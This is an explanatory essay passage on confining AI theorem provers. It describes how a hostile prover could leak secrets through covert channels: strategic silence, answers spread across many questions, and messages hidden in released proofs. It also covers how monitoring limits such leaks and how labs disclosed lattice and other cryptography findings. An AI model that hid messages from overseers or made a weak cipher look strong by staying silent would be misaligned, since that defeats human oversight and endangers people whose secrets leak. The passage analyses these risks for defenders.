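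Innocent explanations for silence don't make the verdict safe to publish. Honest provers often fail, so the criminal can't be sure why a prover is silent. If an honest prover fails half the time and a hostile one stays silent whenever it sees the flaw, silence raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to only about 18%, which is too low for the attack to be worthwhile. But a hostile prover could instead submit a proof only when it sees the flaw. A "yes" would then be as conclusive as the successful update in Moskowitz and Kang's database.

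The firm can avoid this by keeping the verdict to itself. More generally, operators can publish only verdicts from runs whose inputs were all public, and show the rest only to people who already know the secrets.

Later copies of the model make good receivers. They may read the published verdicts during training or while working on another task, and they are likely to treat the same facts as important. An earlier copy with no secret inputs can pass on little beyond its mathematical discoveries. If it has read a firm's confidential code, it could pass on information about that code, and erasing its memory won't remove a message that has already been published. A prover built on a different model might share fewer conventions with its readers, but most large models have learned from much of the same human text. Schroeder de Witt notes that tools for controlling access are well developed, but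 it is far from clear what tools could control common knowledge.

Asking thousands of questions weakens the second condition too. With one bit, the prover and its reader must take it to refer to the same fact. With 11 bits, the prover can use ten to pick one of 1,024 facts and the last to indicate whether it is true. They still need a common way of numbering the facts, but they no longer have to agree on which fact is most important. OpenAI's 4,000 or so problems would have allowed hundreds of such messages.

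### Released proofs and tools

A proof-releasing prover rarely meets the third condition. Even on a cautious count, the Fermat proof had room for a message of about 67 kilobytes. That is enough to describe a secret in detail, so a reader would not have to guess what mattered. One-thousandth of that capacity would still be 67 bytes, which is plenty for a password. The most dependable protection is to give the prover no secrets, but it could still send instructions or other text of its own.

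Tool-using provers are likely to fail all three conditions. Their operators want them to plan, they may work with copies of themselves, and their files can include passwords or unpublished work. Schroeder de Witt argues that the problem gets worse as agents become more useful, because planning, using tools and modeling what others know also help them communicate covertly.

More capable AI also helps defenders monitor agents. But Schroeder de Witt thinks the two effects don't cancel out, because better monitoring mostly reduces how much information leaks, and a smaller leak can still do great harm. This seems right for passwords and short facts about people. It is less convincing where monitoring leads someone to act in time, for example by replacing a stolen password before anyone uses it.

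### Correct theorems that weaken encryption

A theorem can also be dangerous even when nobody has hidden anything in it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that unreleased Claude models had helped find. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, appear to be very hard, and cryptographers use them to build encryption that should resist quantum computers.

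Some systems, including the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, for one family of these problems, as roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, where n measures the size of each structured part. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 makes such an attack take about 131,000 times as long, while an attack that needed 2ⁿ steps would take 2²⁵⁶ times as long.

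The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, found that the attack does not break the current standards. The standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts, so the improvement for large n helps little against them. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks that are already impractical would be much faster. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

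Anthropic handled the danger by choosing when to release the results and to whom. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, so the release also gave defenders useful information.

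Anthropic would still have had to make this decision if the prover had been confined. Confinement limits what a prover can choose to communicate, but the danger in such a result is the answer people asked for. A perfectly confined prover could return a correct proof that an important cipher is weak, and the kernel would accept it. Releasing only the verdict would help by withholding the method of attack, but attackers would still learn that a method exists and is worth looking for, and they might recover parts of it by asking further questions.

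Refusing to ask about encryption would not be enough either. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The attacks need no quantum computer, though they are only slightly faster than exponential. The hypothesis is about logic puzzles, so a person screening questions for danger could easily have let it through.

### What people learned from a warning without details

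Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses in current encryption and have kept the details secret. US agencies announced the discoveries on December 2 and said they posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

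The announcement resembled a verdict without a proof, because the public learned that weaknesses existed but not which systems had them or how to exploit them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how people tried to guess the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods singled out in the government's guidance that the secret result might be an attack on common elliptic-curve encryption that needs no quantum computer. The companies haven't confirmed this. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that bring down important systems, so even a brief warning can have large effects. It can also do a lot of good, since Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had planned.

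The main safeguard in this case is secrecy about the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists further controls that the US National Security Agency is considering, including possible security clearances for sensitive research and limits on how well customers of commercial AI can find weaknesses in encryption. These measures control who learns a result or who may look for one, and would be necessary even if the AI had no covert channel.

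Cryptographers also learn from attacks that fail. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. It counts Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. A verdict-only box would destroy most of the records needed for such a report, and a hostile prover could make a weak cipher look strong by staying silent.
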